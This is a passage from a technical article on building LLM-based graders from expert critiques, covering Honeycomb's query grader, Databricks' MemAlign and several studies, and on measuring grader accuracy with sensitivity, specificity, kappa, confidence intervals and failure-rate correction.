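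The flight label also depends on whether the customer can undo the cancellation, which the example leaves out. If they can restore the booking for free, the missing confirmation is a minor flaw and "critical" is the wrong word. If they lose the fare, many airlines would want a fail. A clearer critique might read: "Pass. The customer asked to cancel and can restore the booking for 24 hours, so the missing confirmation is minor. Fail any irreversible cancellation that the customer hasn't confirmed." This gives the severity of the flaw, the reason the label is still a pass, and the case where the same flaw should be a fail.

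Husain notes that he simplified the interactions for brevity. The table shows the format well, but these critiques would need more work to serve as examples in a real grader's prompt.

### Local rules that a model can't guess

Another of Carter's critiques shows what an expert can add. A user asked for a count of `window-hash` "per hour", and the model wrote a query covering 3,600 seconds, or one hour. Carter marked it bad and explained that at Honeycomb, "per hour" calls for a range of at least 36,000 seconds, or ten hours, so that the user can see an hourly pattern.

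A capable model might infer that one hour of data gives only one hourly figure, but it can't infer that Carter's minimum is ten hours rather than six or 24. One sentence from Carter supplies that minimum, which general instructions to "judge carefully" would not.

Even this critique leaves its scope unclear. If the rule is to show at least ten of whatever interval the user names, a "per minute" query needs ten minutes. If the minimum is always ten hours, the same query needs 600 minutes. Both readings fit the example, so Carter would have to add a sentence or a second example to clarify the rule.

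Users, like experts, often know things that a model doesn't. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) looks at cases where a model could not improve its answer until it received a user's feedback. A strong grader then compared the answers written with and without that feedback. In experiments based on natural conversations, it preferred the answer that had solved the problem only 34–54% of the time, when random guessing would have been right about 50% of the time. A grader that can't recognise the correct answer is unlikely to work out the reason behind a user's feedback unaided.

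### Why good outputs need critiques too

When most outputs pass, an unexplained pass carries little information, as the calculation above showed. It is much more useful if the reviewer explains why the output was acceptable. Honeycomb's grader prompt includes both the failed "slowest trace" query and the IP-address query that passed. The two differ in their filters, calculations, sorting and grouping. Carter mentions the grouping in both critiques, which shows the grader that this difference matters.

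Critiques of passes also show which flaws the reviewer will tolerate. In Husain's table, an assistant books a restaurant without asking about seating or dietary needs, and the reviewer mentions this but still passes the booking. If a grader's examples include complaints only with fails, it could easily learn that any complaint means a fail. The same critiques show a developer which behaviour to keep when rewriting the prompt.

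Some teams explain only the failures. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes graders that check short messages telling Netflix members why they might like a title. Netflix requires a written reason for every fail label. This suits a system where showing members a bad message is worse than rejecting a good one, and where the grader's reason for rejecting a message guides the next draft. A product that must keep false rejections low has more need for written reasons on passes.

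### What happens when the feedback gets better or worse

*iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026) argues that feedback should be specific, justified and actionable, among other qualities, and tests several of these on people. In the experiment, 48 people revised essays with help from GPT-4.1, in three groups of 16. One group saw an overall score and a general comment. The second saw a rubric with a score for each criterion. The third could also click on the rubric to learn why an essay had earned its score and not a higher one, and could ask for edits that would reach a chosen level.

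The essays improved by 16.2, 23.8 and 30.8 points respectively on a 100-point scale based on the rubric. The difference between the second and third groups wasn't statistically reliable on that scale, but it was on a second scale that didn't use the rubric. In another experiment, 36 people wrote rubrics from scratch with the same three kinds of help, and the finished rubrics scored 78.4, 79.7 and 86.3. The people in this experiment found criterion scores without explanations less helpful than a general comment.

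GPT-4.1 both suggested the edits and scored the essays, which could favour the third group. But two English tutors' total scores agreed closely with the model's (0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement). The third group's unaided revisions also improved most from before the main task to after it, so the group seems to have learned something beyond accepting the model's edits. However, that group got explanations and suggested edits together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. It also tested human writers reading a model's feedback, and an automated grader may respond differently to feedback from a human reviewer.

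Netflix's experiment used actual graders and reasons given by humans. Kong and colleagues had a model repeatedly revise each grader's rubric after reading that grader's mistakes. In one version, the model saw only cases where the grader's label was wrong. In the other, it also saw cases where the grader and the human both chose "fail" but for different reasons. They ran both versions on three criteria, with eight different splits of the data.

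On one criterion, revising from wrong labels alone made the grader worse at catching bad messages every time, so the procedure effectively kept the original rubric. Adding the mismatched reasons produced a better rubric. On a second criterion, the reasons helped the grader catch more bad messages but also made it reject more good ones. On the third, the original rubric was already so good that neither version made much difference. The version with reasons also had more cases to learn from, which may explain some of its advantage.

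In *FeedEval*, Chu, Kim and Yi (2026) varied the quality of the feedback used to train models to score student essays and comment on them. The training data combined human scores with comments written by GPT-5.1. For each essay and trait, they generated eight comments and chose the best or worst based on whether a comment referred to specific parts of the essay, gave usable advice, and matched the rubric's description of the score.

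With scores alone, the model Qwen3-8B had an agreement of 0.689 with human scorers, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.676 when the worst comments were added and 0.692 when the best were added. For the weaker Llama3-8B, the figures were 0.528 with scores alone, about 0.56 with the worst comments and about 0.58 with the best. Good comments therefore helped both models more than bad ones, but for Qwen3-8B they were barely better than no comments. Selecting comments on all three qualities worked better than using one or two, which gives some support to including several parts in a critique.

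Polished wording seems to matter less than content. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) compares an expert's brief comments with a more formal rewrite of them as examples for three model graders. The graders judged whether passages from human rights cases supported a finding that someone's rights had been violated, and whether they were enough to establish it. In five of six comparisons, the graders agreed with the expert slightly less when given the formal version, but with only 30 documents none of these differences is reliable. One grader, Llama, agreed with the expert more when it had no examples.

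## Building a grader by putting critiques in its prompt

A developer can build a grader without retraining a model by putting critiques in the grader's prompt. There are three common ways to do this. The developer can paste in whole records as examples, as in Honeycomb's grader. A person or a model can turn the critiques into general rules. Or the developer can store both rules and records, and have software fetch the records most relevant to each new case.

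### The Honeycomb grader

The prompt first states that the model's job is to judge Honeycomb queries, then describes the query language and gives guidelines for judging. Three of Carter's records follow: the IP-address query, which he passed, and the "slowest trace" and "per hour" queries, which he failed. Each record gives the request, the query, the critique and the outcome, in that order and between the same tags. The new request and query come last, followed by a tag that opens a critique, so the model has to write one before it gives a verdict.

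The order matters because a language model generates each part of its answer based on the text before it. When the critique comes first, the verdict can depend on the faults it names. In the reverse order, the model would give a verdict before writing any reasons, and the critique could only justify that verdict. Husain doesn't report trying the reverse order, so we don't know how much putting the critique first helped this grader.

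Husain revised the prompt wherever Carter's entries in the shared spreadsheet differed from the grader's. After three rounds, the grader agreed with Carter more than 90% of the time. About half the queries were bad, so a grader that passed everything would have agreed with Carter only about 50% of the time.

Carter's standard may have changed during those rounds too, since they made him notice his own inconsistencies. If a reviewer's standard becomes more consistent, the examples in the prompt may no longer match it, so the reviewer should recheck them before the team relies on the grader.

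After the first two rounds, Husain usually picks only a few cases at random. He chooses the rest because they are likely to trigger errors he has already found. This is a good way to find new examples for the prompt, but the grader's agreement on cases chosen for their difficulty doesn't show how well it does on ordinary ones.

### What pasted examples leave out

Three examples can't cover much. For instance, none of Carter's deals with a user who asks for the 95th percentile and gets an average, so the grader would have to catch that from the guidelines or from what the model already knows. Husain lists a lack of variety among the common mistakes in grader prompts.

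Adding more records helps, but it makes the prompt longer. Husain considers this less of a problem now that models accept longer prompts and providers can cache the repeated part. But Databricks, a data and AI software company, warns in *Memory scaling for AI agents* that filling a prompt with raw text raises the cost and makes the model reason less well, because irrelevant passages compete for its attention.

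Examples also work less well when the reviewer's standard is hard to put into words. For instance, a passage that isn't quite enough to establish a human rights violation is much harder to recognise than a missing `trace.trace_id`. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, most graders given the expert's comments as examples reached only "fair" agreement with that expert (between 0.2 and 0.4, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance).

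### What rules get wrong

A rule covers many cases in one sentence, but whoever writes it has to decide which cases it should apply to. Carter's "per hour" critique could become "a query needs a time range of at least ten hours". That rule would fail a good query that looks up errors from the last five minutes. The original record would be less likely to cause this mistake, because it includes the request that made ten hours necessary.

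Rules taken from different critiques can also contradict each other. Carter praised the IP-address query for avoiding "additional complexities" and failed the "slowest trace" query for lacking a grouping. A model could turn these critiques into the rules "keep queries simple" and "add a grouping when the user asks about traces". For a trace query with two groupings, the first rule would count against the query and the second in its favour, and neither rule takes priority.

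Making the rules clearer doesn't solve this if the clarification doesn't come from the reviewer. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) used a panel of five graders to test rubrics that a model had clarified without seeing any human labels. The graders agreed with one another more often after the change, but they didn't agree with humans more often. A model can make a rubric less ambiguous by choosing one reading of it, but that may not be the reading the reviewer had in mind.

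### How MemAlign stores and retrieves critiques

Databricks' *MemAlign* (2026) describes a system that keeps both rules and examples. In one illustration, a user asks for revenue by customer segment in the last quarter of 2024. A general-purpose grader passes the resulting database query as correct and efficient. The company's expert fails it because it reads raw tables instead of a certified view (a version of the data the company has approved), doesn't exclude cancelled orders, and doesn't convert currencies. A model couldn't have applied the company's policy on certified views without being given it.

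MemAlign would handle this record as follows:

1. The expert gives a verdict and explains it.
2. A language model extracts general rules from the explanation, such as "Always prefer certified views over raw tables". MemAlign adds them to a list that it calls semantic memory.
3. MemAlign saves the case itself in a second store, called episodic memory, which mainly holds hard cases that the grader got wrong.
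4. When a new query arrives, MemAlign puts all the rules in the grader's prompt, along with the most similar stored cases. To find them, it has another model turn each text into a list of numbers, in such a way that similar texts get similar numbers.
5. If the company changes its policy, a developer marks the outdated records, and MemAlign removes them and what it learned from them.

MemAlign is part of MLflow, an open-source toolkit for developing AI systems. According to MLflow's *MemAlign Optimizer (Experimental)*, the grader retrieves five examples by default, and its instructions end with the rules, which a developer can read. MLflow's *Judge Alignment* recommends at least ten records, with at least 30% of them good and at least 30% bad.

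Deleting old judgments helps with criteria drift because the team doesn't have to rebuild the grader, but someone still has to notice that a judgment is out of date. Databricks reports that its agents, which use a similar memory, sometimes cited mistaken work from earlier runs and then reused the results with more confidence, so a stored error can do more damage than an isolated one.

Retrieval can also miss a useful record. A request such as "which checkout took longest?" may need the lesson from "show me slowest trace", though the two share hardly any words. If the search doesn't return that record, the grader has only the general rule. Databricks thinks this gap between what a system has stored and what it can find may be the main limit on such memories.

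### Databricks' tests of MemAlign

Databricks ran its own tests, using GPT-4.1-mini as the grader's model. It compared MemAlign with three prompt optimisers, MIPROv2, SIMBA and GEPA, from the DSPy toolkit. The tests covered five kinds of judgment:

- whether answers were correct (the FinanceBench and HotpotQA datasets)
- whether answers were faithful to their source (HaluBench)
- whether health answers were safe, using 12 criteria and the labels of medical experts at the health-app company Flo Health
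- which of two answers people preferred (two subsets of Auto-J)
- how well answers met ten specific criteria, such as humour or cultural awareness, on a scale from 1 to 5 (Feedback-Collection)

From each dataset, Databricks used 50 examples to build the grader and kept the rest for testing. It ran each experiment three times.

MemAlign and the optimisers differed most in cost and speed. On the ten specific criteria, adapting a grader to up to 50 examples cost about $0.03 and took about 40 seconds with MemAlign, compared with $1 to $5 and 9 to 85 minutes with the optimisers. A reviewer using MemAlign can correct the grader and see the effect almost at once.

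However, searching the store adds 0.8 to 1 second to each later judgment. If the grader handles one output at a time, this delay cancels out the time saved after 500 to 6,300 outputs. MemAlign's speed is therefore most useful to a team that still changes its grader often. A team with a settled standard and millions of outputs to check may prefer to wait an hour for an optimiser and get a grader that needs no search.

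The quality results were closer. On the held-out sets, Databricks found that MemAlign did better than the optimisers at judging whether answers were correct, and about as well on the other four kinds of judgment. On the examples used to build the grader, MemAlign was often right more than 90% of the time, while the optimisers tended to level off between 70% and 90%. This second result isn't evidence of better judgment on new cases, because the store may contain the case the grader is judging, along with the answer. It is still reassuring for a reviewer who doesn't want to correct the same mistake twice.

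Databricks also compared versions of MemAlign built from labels alone, from written feedback alone, and from both. The comparison covered a single criterion, whether a model correctly interprets an industry's technical terms. Feedback had a slight advantage over labels with five or fewer examples, and the gap narrowed as the number of examples grew. Databricks concludes that experts should explain their reasoning if they have time for only a handful of cases, and that labels alone may be enough otherwise.

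This comparison supports critiques less strongly than the calculation in which one critique was worth about 22 labels, perhaps partly because the criterion was general. A capable model already has a good idea of what misusing a technical term looks like, so a critique adds less than it would for a company's private rule about certified views. GPT-4 wrote the feedback in Feedback-Collection, so the comparison doesn't show what a human expert's critiques would have contributed.

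In the same tests, removing either the rules or the stored examples made the grader worse. The choice of model mattered less as examples accumulated. GPT-4.1-mini started well behind GPT-5.2 but matched it after 50 examples.

### Grading Genie Code's notebooks

A second test involved the harder job of grading machine-learning notebooks, which are documents that combine code, results and explanations. Genie Code, a Databricks tool, wrote the notebooks. In *Using MemAlign to Improve Evaluation of Traditional Machine Learning in Genie Code*, Nosov, Martinović and colleagues built nine graders, one for each aspect of a notebook, such as how it trains a model or fills in missing data. Human experts scored 50 notebooks from 1 to 3 on each aspect that applied and gave short reasons.

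The graders started with the same rubrics as the experts but often gave scores that were too high. To test MemAlign, the team divided the notebooks into four groups, built each grader from three groups (about 38 notebooks) and tested it on the fourth. They then repeated the test with the rules alone. The table shows the average gap between the grader's score and the human score, and how much each version of MemAlign reduced it.

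| Aspect of the notebook | Original gap | Reduction with rules and examples | Reduction with rules alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model | 0.680 | 0.500 | 0.420 |
| Using the trained model | 0.562 | 0.438 | 0.294 (may be chance) |
| Filling in missing data | 0.474 | 0.421 | none |
| Logging experiments | 0.062 | no reliable change | gap grew by 0.334 |

With both rules and examples, the graders improved reliably on three of the nine aspects, all of which had started with large gaps. Four others had started with gaps of 0.10 or less, so there was little to gain. MemAlign also didn't reduce the original gap of 0.407 on how well the notebook explored its data. The human experts disagreed with each other most on this aspect, and Nosov and colleagues think their conflicting scores left MemAlign with nothing consistent to learn.

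Almost every grader got worse when it was given the rules without the stored notebooks. This surprised the team, who had expected the notebooks to confuse the graders because 50 are too few to include a close match for every new one. The rules even made graders that had been accurate before less accurate, such as the one for logging experiments. A plausible explanation is that a rule drawn from a few notebooks sounded stricter or broader than the experts intended, and that the examples showed the grader how far to apply it.

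Some of these figures come from a small number of notebooks, because the graders skip aspects that don't apply, such as handling missing data when a notebook's data is complete. The gap for missing data fell from 0.474 to 0.053, which matches a drop from 9/19 to 1/19, so this result may come from as few as 19 notebooks. Databricks makes both Genie Code and MemAlign, so this is another test by the developer.

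### Tests outside Databricks

Researchers at Tongji University used the same idea in *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations* (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2026) to check whether chatbots' answers comply with Chinese content rules. A model reads a legal expert's comment on a wrong verdict, then writes a general rule and a corrected example. The system adds the rule only if it doesn't conflict with existing ones. A separate store holds borderline cases, including one where the expert wrote only "Hard to say".

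With 50 expert comments, one grader caught 81.8% of violations, up from 59.1%. The published rates imply that the 249 test cases included 22 violations, and that the grader caught 18 of them, up from 13, while its false alarms rose from five to seven. A majority vote of three such graders caught 21 violations with two false alarms. The improvement is large, but for the single grader it amounts to five more violations. Cui and colleagues didn't test how much the conflict check contributed.

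*Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory* (Hassell, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a larger study by the AI company Megagon Labs, directly compares examples, rules and retrieval. It tested six models on seven datasets, with tasks that included sorting puzzles, medical questions and predicting which of two games a person would prefer. For each training question, a model saw the right answer and wrote a critique explaining it. The table gives the average improvement in percentage points.

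| Added to the prompt | Gain over no help | Gain over similar cases with answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Five similar cases with answers | 3.5 | – |
| Five similar cases with critiques | 7.6 | 4.1 |
| Rules distilled from all the critiques | 3.7 | 0.2 |
| Both the rules and the five critiqued cases | 8.1 | 4.6 |

Critiques clearly helped when they came attached to similar cases. Distilled rules were no better on average than plain answers, and adding them to the critiqued cases gained only half a point. Hassell and colleagues also tested splitting each critique into the reason for that answer and the general lesson. The general lesson alone gave the best result in only one of 21 comparisons. Like the Genie Code test, this suggests that rules work best as a supplement to examples.

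Rules did much better than examples on one task, a set of puzzles where the model gpt-oss-20b had to sort a list under three conditions. It solved 58% of them without help and 72% with rules alone. With five similar puzzles and their answers, it solved only 34%, mostly because it used up its word limit before answering. Hassell and colleagues suspect that the search found puzzles with similar wording that needed different reasoning. A grader could have the same problem if two requests look alike but need different standards.

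The advantage of critiques also shrank with a stronger model. With GPT-5, adding both kinds of memory improved on plain answers by only 1.2 points on average, perhaps because the model could infer many of the reasons itself. If so, reviewers who use a strong model should focus on explaining what it can't infer, such as Carter's ten-hour minimum.

Models can also rely too much on a critique. GPT-5 solved 81.6% of the sorting puzzles unaided, but only 26% when given a critique that argued for a wrong answer. This was an extreme test because the false critique was about the same puzzle GPT-5 was solving, whereas a grader normally retrieves critiques of other cases. It still shows that a capable model won't reliably reject a reviewer's mistake.

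These results apply only partly to graders, because the models were answering questions rather than judging other models' outputs, and no human wrote the critiques.

### Finding rules from labels alone

A developer who has labels but no critiques can still look for grading rules. Meng and Mao (2025), in *Learned-Rule-Augmented Large Language Model Evaluators*, had a model propose criteria for a task, such as organisation or word choice for student essays. A search program then combined the criteria and made each one stricter or more lenient. It tested each combination by having the model score labelled examples with it, and favoured combinations whose scores were closest to the human ones. The search used 200 labelled examples for each task.

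The rules helped most on essays. DeepSeek-V2.5's agreement with human scores, where 1 is perfect, was 0.055 when the model made up its own criteria and 0.298 with the learned rules. For the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 0.122 to 0.316. Both models also became better at judging summaries. The rules helped DeepSeek predict the star ratings of product reviews but had no effect on two Qwen models' predictions.

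The search chose five of the six criteria in the essays' human rubric, missing only the one for conventions such as spelling and grammar. Meng and Mao calculate that this would happen by chance only 2.4% of the time. However, they had named all six in the prompt that generated the ten candidates, so the search picked the five from a list and didn't discover them from the scores.

The main weakness of learning from labels alone is that the search can only choose among rules the model thinks of. It might well find that good queries group their results, but it's unlikely to propose a local rule such as Carter's ten-hour minimum. Labels are more useful when the criteria are familiar and the question is how strictly to apply them.

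### Editing by hand or by program

Husain's preference for editing grader prompts by hand dates from 2024, and automated methods have since become much easier to use. MLflow can now adapt a grader with MemAlign, SIMBA or GEPA in a few lines of code, and the Genie Code team built each version of a grader in about 25 seconds.

Neither Databricks test included a grader that a skilled person had revised over several rounds, so the tests don't show that Husain was wrong. The nearest comparison involves a system that answers business questions from a database. In one Databricks test, it scored 33% with instructions written by experts and over 50% with a memory built from 62 records of past conversations. In another, a memory of labelled examples beat the experts' instructions by about 5%. These results suggest that people leave out a lot when they write instructions from scratch, but Husain's method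 also starts from reviewed cases.

Husain's view also allows some automation. The same guide recommends choosing examples to suit each new case, which is half of what MemAlign does. He was sceptical of programs that rewrite the instructions, and the poor results for rules alone partly support his doubts. A team can guard against bad rules by having the expert read the distilled list before the grader uses it. Carter, for example, would probably have noticed immediately if "per hour" had become a rule about every query.

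## Measuring whether the grader matches the reviewer

The Honeycomb grader agreed with Carter more than 90% of the time, which was informative because about half the queries were bad. Most products fail less often, and the rarer failures are, the less you can learn about a grader from its agreement rate.

### Why raw agreement misleads

Suppose a reviewer labels 100 outputs and marks 10 of them bad. A grader that passes everything agrees with the reviewer on the 90 good outputs, so its agreement is 90%, but it catches nothing. Compare it with a working grader that makes some mistakes in both directions:

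| | Grader fails the output | Grader passes the output |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer marked it bad | 8 | 2 |
| Reviewer marked it good | 9 | 81 |

The working grader agrees with the reviewer on 8 + 81 = 89 outputs, so it scores slightly lower on raw agreement than the useless one. Other measures distinguish the two graders better.

| Measure | What it is | Working grader | Passes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
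| Sensitivity (or recall) | Share of bad outputs caught | 8/10 = 80% | 0/10 = 0% |
| Specificity | Share of good outputs passed | 81/90 = 90% | 90/90 = 100% |
| Precision | Share of the grader's fails that are really bad | 8/17 = 47% | undefined (no fails) |
| Cohen's kappa | Agreement beyond chance | 0.53 | 0 |

Cohen's kappa is

κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

where *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* is the agreement expected by chance. The reviewer fails 10% of outputs and the working grader fails 17%. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would fail an output 0.10 × 0.17 = 1.7% of the time and both would pass it 0.90 × 0.83 = 74.7% of the time. That makes *pₑ* 0.764, and κ is (0.89 − 0.764) / (1 − 0.764) = 0.53. For the grader that passes everything, *pₑ* is 0.90, the same as its observed agreement, so κ is zero.

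Kappa and precision still depend on how common failures are. The next table holds the working grader's sensitivity at 80% and specificity at 90%, and varies only the share of bad outputs.

| Share of outputs that are bad | Agreement | Precision | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85% | 89% | 0.70 |
| 10% | 89% | 47% | 0.53 |
| 2% | 90% | 14% | 0.21 |

The grader is equally good in every row, but kappa changes with the failure rate, so a team can't compare kappas from two datasets with different failure rates. Precision is still worth knowing if a person has to read everything the grader rejects. At a 2% failure rate, six out of seven rejected outputs would be fine.

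*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends choosing graders by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which doesn't change with the failure rate. It describes two graders that Meta tested on 1,000 outputs, 83 of which were violations. Grader A caught 63 violations and raised 133 false alarms, while grader B caught 47 and raised 69. B had higher agreement (90% against 85%) and a higher kappa when calculated from the same counts (0.42 against 0.38), but A had higher balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75).

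Their argument is about comparing models. If one model's true failure rate is Δ higher than another's, the grader reports a difference of (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × Δ. The multiplier, called Youden's *J*, is 0.61 for A and 0.49 for B, so A shrinks real differences less. But A also fails more outputs overall, which makes its reported rate vary more from sample to sample. At this failure rate the two effects almost cancel, so A is barely better than B at detecting a small difference. In 100,000 simulated comparisons, choosing by balanced accuracy found the best of three graders 75% of the time, compared with 68% for choosing by agreement. Collot and colleagues drew the simulated graders' error rates at random, which made half of them worse than guessing, so the advantage may differ among graders that a team would seriously consider.

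On hamel.dev, Husain and Shankar recommend tracking sensitivity and specificity separately and setting a target for each based on how harmful a missed failure and a false alarm would be. This seems better than any single number when one kind of error is much worse than the other. Readers should check what "positive" means in each paper, though. On hamel.dev, as here, it means a failure, but in some papers it means a correct output, which swaps sensitivity and specificity.

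### What a small sample can show

If a grader matches the reviewer on 27 of 30 records, its measured agreement is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 74% to 97%. Intervals calculated this way include the true value in about 95% of samples. This one comes from Wilson's formula:

( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* )

with *p* = 0.9, *n* = 30 and *z* = 1.96. The grader could be wrong about one output in four or about one in thirty.

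Sensitivity is harder to measure because only the bad outputs count towards it. A grader that catches 8 of 10 bad outputs has an estimated sensitivity of 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of 49% to 94%. Catching 40 of 50 gives the same estimate but narrows the interval to 67% to 89%. When a product fails 10% of the time, a reviewer has to label about 500 random outputs to find 50 bad ones.

hamel.dev advises labelling 100 to 200 examples for each kind of failure, with 30 to 50 good and 30 to 50 bad ones in the final test where possible. Most teams will have to search for failures to reach those numbers. Searching changes the share of bad outputs in the set, which distorts agreement, precision and kappa. Sensitivity and specificity remain usable if the failures the team finds are like the ones it doesn't find. If the team finds them by looking through outputs that the grader has rejected,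 sensitivity will look far too high.

### Training, tuning and held-out records

The same guide divides the labelled records into three sets. The training records, 10–20% of the total, may appear in the grader's prompt. The team uses the tuning records, another 40–45%, to compare versions of the prompt and study disagreements. It uses the held-out set, the remaining 40–45%, only once, after the last change.

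The tuning records can't serve as the final test, even though none of them appears in the prompt, because the team uses them to choose between versions. Suppose a team writes 20 versions of a prompt that each match the reviewer 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. On 30 tuning records, the highest-scoring version will more likely than not match the reviewer at least 28 times, or 93%. The team would then expect 93% on new outputs but get 80%. The held-out set has the same problem if the team looks at the result, changes the prompt and tests on the same records again, so each new round of changes needs fresh records for its final test.

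Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026), in *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, show how little a very small test can establish. They built a grader for ChatInvent, an AstraZeneca assistant that answers chemists' questions by running specialist software. Five experts scored its answers to 30 questions on completeness, relevance, clarity and whether the assistant had stayed within its scope. The majority vote counted as the correct score. An optimiser then selected eight examples for the grader's prompt from 20 of the scored answers.

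On the other 10 answers, the grader's average alignment with the experts rose from 0.80 to 0.86, with full credit for an exact match and half credit for a score one step off. Each answer has four scores, so the gain is 2.5 points of credit out of 40, equivalent to correcting five scores that were one step off. Granqvist and colleagues give no confidence interval for this gain.

The 10 test answers had also influenced the choice of the grader's model, because the team picked Gemini 3.1 Pro for agreeing best with the experts on all 30 answers. The same model ran with and without the examples, so this choice doesn't explain the gain, but it could have raised both figures. The experts' majority vote also rated no answers bad for relevance or clarity, so the test couldn't show whether the grader would catch an irrelevant or confusing answer. The result is a reasonable sign that 20 records can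 help a grader, but it is a poor estimate of how much they help.

### How well people agree with each other

A grader can't be expected to match labels better than the labels match the reviewer's standard. Suppose a reviewer has a clear standard but mislabels one output in ten by mistake. If the reviewer labels the same outputs twice, the two sets of labels will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), and a grader that applied the standard perfectly would match either set only 90% of the time. A team that keeps rewriting the prompt to get from 90% to 95% would be fitting the grader to the reviewer's mistakes.

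Granqvist and colleagues measured this by showing the experts five of the questions twice. The experts repeated their earlier scores 82% of the time on average, but the scale had only three steps and there were very few repeats. Chance-corrected agreement between experts was 0.63 on completeness but only 0.12 to 0.27 on the other three criteria. Some of those low figures reflect how rarely anyone marked an answer down, which lowers this statistic just as it lowers kappa. But the disagreement about scope was real, since one expert thought the assistant had fallen short on one of the 30 answers and another thought it had on 13.

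The grader agreed with the majority vote more than pairs of experts agreed with each other. This comparison can make a grader look better than the experts because a majority vote removes much of each person's inconsistency. A fairer test would compare each expert with the majority of the other four, and the grader with those same majorities.

Human agreement is a useful guide to when more tuning is pointless, but it can't establish that the verdicts are correct. A grader may reach the right verdict for the wrong reason or share the reviewers' mistakes.

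### Correcting the reported failure rate

To measure how often their product fails, teams often run the grader on thousands of unlabelled outputs. The share it rejects usually differs from the true failure rate. If 20 of 100 outputs are bad, the working grader catches 16 of them and wrongly rejects 8 of the 80 good ones, so the measured failure rate is 24% instead of 20%.

A team that knows the grader's error rates can undo this:

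true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a sensitivity of 0.8, a specificity of 0.9 and a reported rate of 24%, the corrected rate is (0.24 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.14 / 0.7 = 20%. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to graders.

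The correction also affects comparisons between prompts. Earlier, a grader gave 65% to Query Assistant's current prompt and 75% to a candidate. If that grader had these error rates for both prompts, the true figures would be about 64% and 79%, so the candidate's lead would be about 15 points instead of 10.

Lee and colleagues show that the formula still works when failures are more common in the labelled records than in the product, if the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. A team can therefore measure the grader's error rates on a set with equal numbers of good and bad outputs and use those rates for a product that rarely fails.

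The corrected rate is less certain than it looks, because the grader's error rates are also estimates. Suppose the 24% comes from 1,000 outputs, and the sensitivity and specificity come from 50 bad and 50 good records. The standard variance formula then gives a range of about 9% to 31% for the true rate. Running the grader on a million outputs would hardly narrow this range, since most of the uncertainty comes from the 100 labelled records. If the reviewer instead labelled 100 random outputs and the team used only those labels to estimate the rate, the range would be narrower, at about 12% to 28%.

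Here the reviewer's labels alone give a better estimate than the grader with its correction. Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected grader does better. If the grader recognises good and bad outputs equally well, it must be right at least 85% of the time, even in the most favourable case, where half the outputs are bad. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's preferences between chatbots' answers, was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another collection of compared answers. A grader can still be worth building to find individual bad outputs, but a team that only wants an overall failure rate may do better to label a random sample.

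### When the correction breaks

The formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is Youden's *J* again. An error of one point in the reported rate moves the corrected rate by 1.4 points when *J* is 0.7, and by 10 points when *J* is 0.1. When *J* is zero, the grader is no better than guessing and its reported rate can't be corrected. The formula can also give impossible answers, such as a corrected rate of −3% when the working grader reports a failure rate of 8%. That grader wrongly fails 10% of good outputs, so it should report at least 10%. A lower rate means that either the sample was unusual or the specificity is wrong.

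Grader error rates measured on one system can give a misleading corrected failure rate for another. Suppose a new prompt fails 20% of the time, just as the old one did, but its failures are harder to spot, so the grader catches only half of them. The reported failure rate falls from 24% to 18%. With the old sensitivity, the formula gives a corrected rate of 11%, and the team would think it had nearly halved its failures when it had only made them harder to detect.

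Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case in which the correction made the estimate worse. Two graders marked answers to biology exam questions by the models Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. The exam has an answer key, so the true scores were known. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the grader Mistral Large scored it 12.7 points lower. A correction that used the same error rates for both models widened this estimated deficit to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49.

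This happened because the grader's *J* was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the resulting interval, from 64 points behind to 53 ahead, was too wide to be useful. Another method, PPI++, starts from the human labels for each model and gives the grader's verdicts less weight when they are less informative. It correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, and its interval still missed the true difference.

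Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each model and checking whether the difference between them could be zero. This would have given a clear warning in biology. It wouldn't have been enough in mathematics, where the difference in *J* could have been zero. The models were almost tied there, but using the shared correction still led to the confident conclusion that Gemma 3 was behind. A team comparing two prompts should therefore label some outputs from each prompt.

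### What constrained maximum likelihood adds

The standard correction first estimates the grader's error rates from the labelled records and then treats those estimates as fixed. With few records, they can be far off. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate everything together instead:

1. A reviewer and the grader both judge a small set of outputs, and the grader alone judges a much larger set.
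2. The small set gives a plausible range for the grader's sensitivity and another for its false-alarm rate (1 − specificity).
3. A program searches for the failure rate, sensitivity and false-alarm rate that together make all the observed verdicts most probable, without letting the error rates leave their ranges.

The ranges are 75% credible intervals: given the records, and assuming all values were equally likely beforehand, the true value has a 75% chance of being inside. The intervals narrow as the team labels more outputs. If the grader caught 8 of 10 bad outputs, the interval for its sensitivity is about 60% to 88%. If it caught 80 of 100, the interval is about 75% to 84%.

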